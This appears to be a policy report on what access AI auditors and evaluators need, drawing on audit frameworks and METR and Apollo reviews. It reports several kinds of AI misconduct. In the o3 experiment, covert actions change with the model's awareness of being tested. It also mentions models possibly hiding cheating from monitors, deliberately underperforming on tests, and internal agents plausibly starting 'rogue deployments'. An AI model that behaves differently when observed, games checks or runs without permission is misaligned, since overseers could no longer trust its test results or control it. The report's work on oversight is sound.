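| DSA yearly audit | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the platform has run or agrees to run experiments | Partly | No |
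| DSA data for researchers | Partly | Yes | Partly, from the platform's past experiments | Partly | No |
| DSA powers of the Commission | Yes | Yes | Partly, from past experiments and monitored remedies | Partly, if there is evidence about how users respond | Weak evidence, if access includes the weights |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, if authorities obtain the code | No |
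| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Partly, for conditions that testers can write as inputs | Partly | Weak evidence, if access includes the weights |
| New York City hiring audits | Partly, from supplied data | Yes, for selection rates | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Partly, from the company's own reports | No | No | No | No |
| Federal access before release | Terms not public | Probably, if officials can query the model | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
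| White House Accord | Partly, on whether controls ran | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |

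## What access audit proposals and voluntary agreements assume

The White House Accord does not specify what access auditors should have, so each company has to agree on this with its own auditor. They could draw on several proposals that researchers have published, but most of these are designed for finding dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. An auditor who has to support a claim about a system's objective may need different material.

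### Is query access enough?

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it balances the auditor's needs against trade secrets and privacy and makes audits efficient and easy to standardise. To decide whether an auditor needs more, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by assuming that the company complies, then asks how unlikely the evidence would be if that were true.

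This works well for claims about outputs. Suppose the video platform claims that at most 10% of the videos it recommends to teenagers are about dieting. An auditor enters a representative set of teenagers' viewing histories, and 140 of the 1,000 recommendations are about dieting. A recommender that kept to the limit would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 audits, so the auditor can reject the claim.

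Testing whether the recommender selects for satisfaction or for minutes watched is harder. If both kinds of recommender would make the same choices for every history the auditor enters, the results cannot show which kind it is. A test that wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies would then catch only 5% of dishonest ones, and more such queries would not improve it. The auditor needs an input for which the two objectives lead to different choices, such as a video that people finish but regret, and has to learn about the regret from another source.

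Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient. They want auditors to have the model's weights so that auditors can mount stronger attacks, examine internal activity and retrain the model. They also want auditors to have documents and data, which would let them examine how the company built the system and design tests to suit it. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs.

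The experiments with planted objectives support the request for documents and data more clearly than the request for weights. In the 2025 game, training documents revealed what the model's quirks had in common. In *AuditBench*, tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse than the best black-box methods. Documents can also show which reward the developer used, which an auditor could not establish with any number of queries.

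The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Cen and Alur propose only a minimum. Both cover only the system and the company's records, so neither provides the evidence about viewers needed to support a claim about incentives.

### Seven levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

- **AAL-1** takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000–600,000. The auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning and can switch off its safety filters, but otherwise relies heavily on the company's statements.
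- **AAL-2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor interviews staff, sees samples of training logs and data, and repeats some of the company's own tests.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years. The auditor gets white-box access to every model, the training data, and authority to examine any system or decision.
- **AAL-4** adds unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception.

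The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments begin soon.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They match the levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of the model's internal activity and train it on their own data. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

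All seven levels could support behaviour claims, and counterfactual claims about conditions the auditor can enter as inputs. They differ more in how well they support the other three types of claim, and in how much they reveal about the *deployment setting* (the instructions, tools, safeguards and users that surround a model in use).

| Level | Deployment setting | Record claims | Incentive claims | Goal claims |
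|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Safety filters; overview of other safeguards | Mostly on the company's word | No | No |
| AAL-2 | All safeguards; past incidents; check that the audited model is the one in use | Yes, in the areas sampled | Partly, from samples of training data and logs | Weak evidence |
| AAL-3 | Continuous monitoring of systems in use | Yes, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | Partly, if there is evidence about how users respond | Weak evidence |
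| AAL-4 | The same, with deployment settings and tamper-evident logs | Yes, even if the company tries to deceive | Partly, as for AAL-3 | Weak evidence |
| AL1 | System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), tools and permissions | Little | No | No |
| AL2 | Also detailed tool configurations and sampling settings | Partly | No | Weak evidence |
| AL3 | Also the design of the software that runs the model as an agent | Partly | Only if the company adds the reward function | Weak evidence |

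The assurance levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. That trust matters a lot for record claims, but even an honest company's records may not be enough to determine its system's objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal as a risk, but it gives a sample conclusion for each level and none identifies what a model pursues. The sample for AAL-1 is that the auditor found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample for AAL-4 is that hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on further training.

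Even at AL3, the list of information for evaluators covers training data in detail but does not mention the reward function or the tasks used in reinforcement learning. An evaluator would receive the model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave, but not the reward that shaped what it learned. This omission makes sense in a scheme for measuring dangerous abilities, but an auditor of objectives would have to ask for the reward separately.

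Both schemes give auditors little real traffic. The access levels include none, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors to simulate realistic traffic in a secure test environment. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would let auditors watch a system in use, and their authority to examine any process should extend to the company's past experiments on users. No level explicitly lets an auditor order a new experiment.

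Time also limits what evaluators can do. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that a short access period leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Claims about motives are especially hard to test under these conditions because they usually take several attempts.

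### Apollo's case for looking inside

Apollo Research, which tests leading companies' models for deception before release, wants deeper access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume this recognition affects any black-box result.

Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers deleted the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other transcripts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies could not have run either experiment, because both required editing the model's reasoning.

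Apollo therefore asks for the model's raw written reasoning, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activations. If a company can suppress a model's internal signs that it is in a test, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders do not need it.

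Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the o3 result is still a good reason to grant it. The case for access is stronger for detecting whether a model suspects a test than for identifying its objective. Reducing a model's suspicion could make an invented environment seem real to it, but the user replies and command results would still be invented.

Parity could also extend beyond Apollo's proposal, which covers tests for loss of control. If a video platform's auditors had the same access as its engineers, they could compare recommenders on randomly chosen users. This would come closer to environment access than any of the seven levels.

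### METR's list for incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out what investigators of serious incidents should receive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
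- use complete transcripts or the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- have a language model search the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

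This list suits questions about motives much better than the general schemes do. Auditors can run the models to test counterfactual claims, and search the training data to check whether training rewarded the behaviour. Retraining, like moving the mouse's cheese, gives the system a chance to learn something different, but it doesn't show how real users or other companies' computers would respond.

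METR's investigators at OpenAI received much less the following month, and could not even run the main model.

### What METR could not confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what access to documents can achieve. One of the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a report on Claude Opus 4. That report claimed the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that stayed the same across interactions, and METR "mostly" agreed.

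METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, and another was that no version of the model had deliberately done badly in tests. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

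In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its motives out of its reasoning, so an auditor who had accepted the first answer would have put too much trust in the transcripts, even if nobody at Anthropic had meant to mislead.

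METR also argued that Anthropic, by training Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, could have rewarded the model for cheating in ways nobody noticed. As evidence against this, Anthropic reported that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its cheating. METR was also not reassured by auditors' success at finding planted objectives, because the planted behaviours were broad and easy to trigger.

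METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. Its later reviews also relied on evidence that had little to do with the model's goals. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. But it worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

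Public use had supplied some of the environment that the tests lacked. Evidence from public use arrives too late for a decision about release, and it is of little help in assessing a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances. It mattered again in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

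In the August 2026 report, Anthropic again made a claim about goals, calling it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the models' actual training, and its alignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the argument for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

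If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, reviewers can agree that the risk of one is low without settling what goal the model pursues. This reasoning becomes less useful as models become more capable.

METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In a June progress report, METR said the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis let it reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier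 projects had needed.

The companies could not veto the report, but METR says the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. All four stayed, but a withdrawal would have had the same effect as removing unfavourable rows from a log. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

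### Why companies limit access

Companies say they withhold information mainly because criminals could misuse it and competitors could profit from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material.

Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out parts of its architecture. They also warn that leaked records of successful attacks on safeguards could help criminals, and that evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry know-how between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

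These risks are real, but many of the remedies are familiar. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators examine the model through a controlled interface. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", who see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* also borrows the rule from financial auditing that an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

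Secrecy about training especially hinders audits of objectives. The reward function, the training tasks and the reasons for choosing one version of a model over another are the best evidence of what a company trained its system to do, but they are also valuable to competitors.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026 in an attempt to let evaluators see confidential material and still publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now have company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly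 whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Having evaluators work alongside staff could fix several weaknesses of the earlier reviews. The evaluators can look for documents nobody thought to send them, and they do not have to depend on one volunteer for an interview. They may also hear about an error like the one over training pressure before the company has written its report.

Critics object that close contact also compromises the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic compares the arrangement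 to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but those supervisors answer to a government and the banks cannot remove them.

METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report gives this objection some support. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements along the way. That pressure could increase when evaluators work in the company's offices.

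One safeguard would be for evaluators to publish their evidence, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, so that readers need not rely on the evaluators' judgement. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should act more like scientists, who look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

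METR's first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows how difficult this is. Published on 5 November, it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

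In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could not weigh those interpretations themselves. In October, by contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's report, and the company had redacted nothing from their review.
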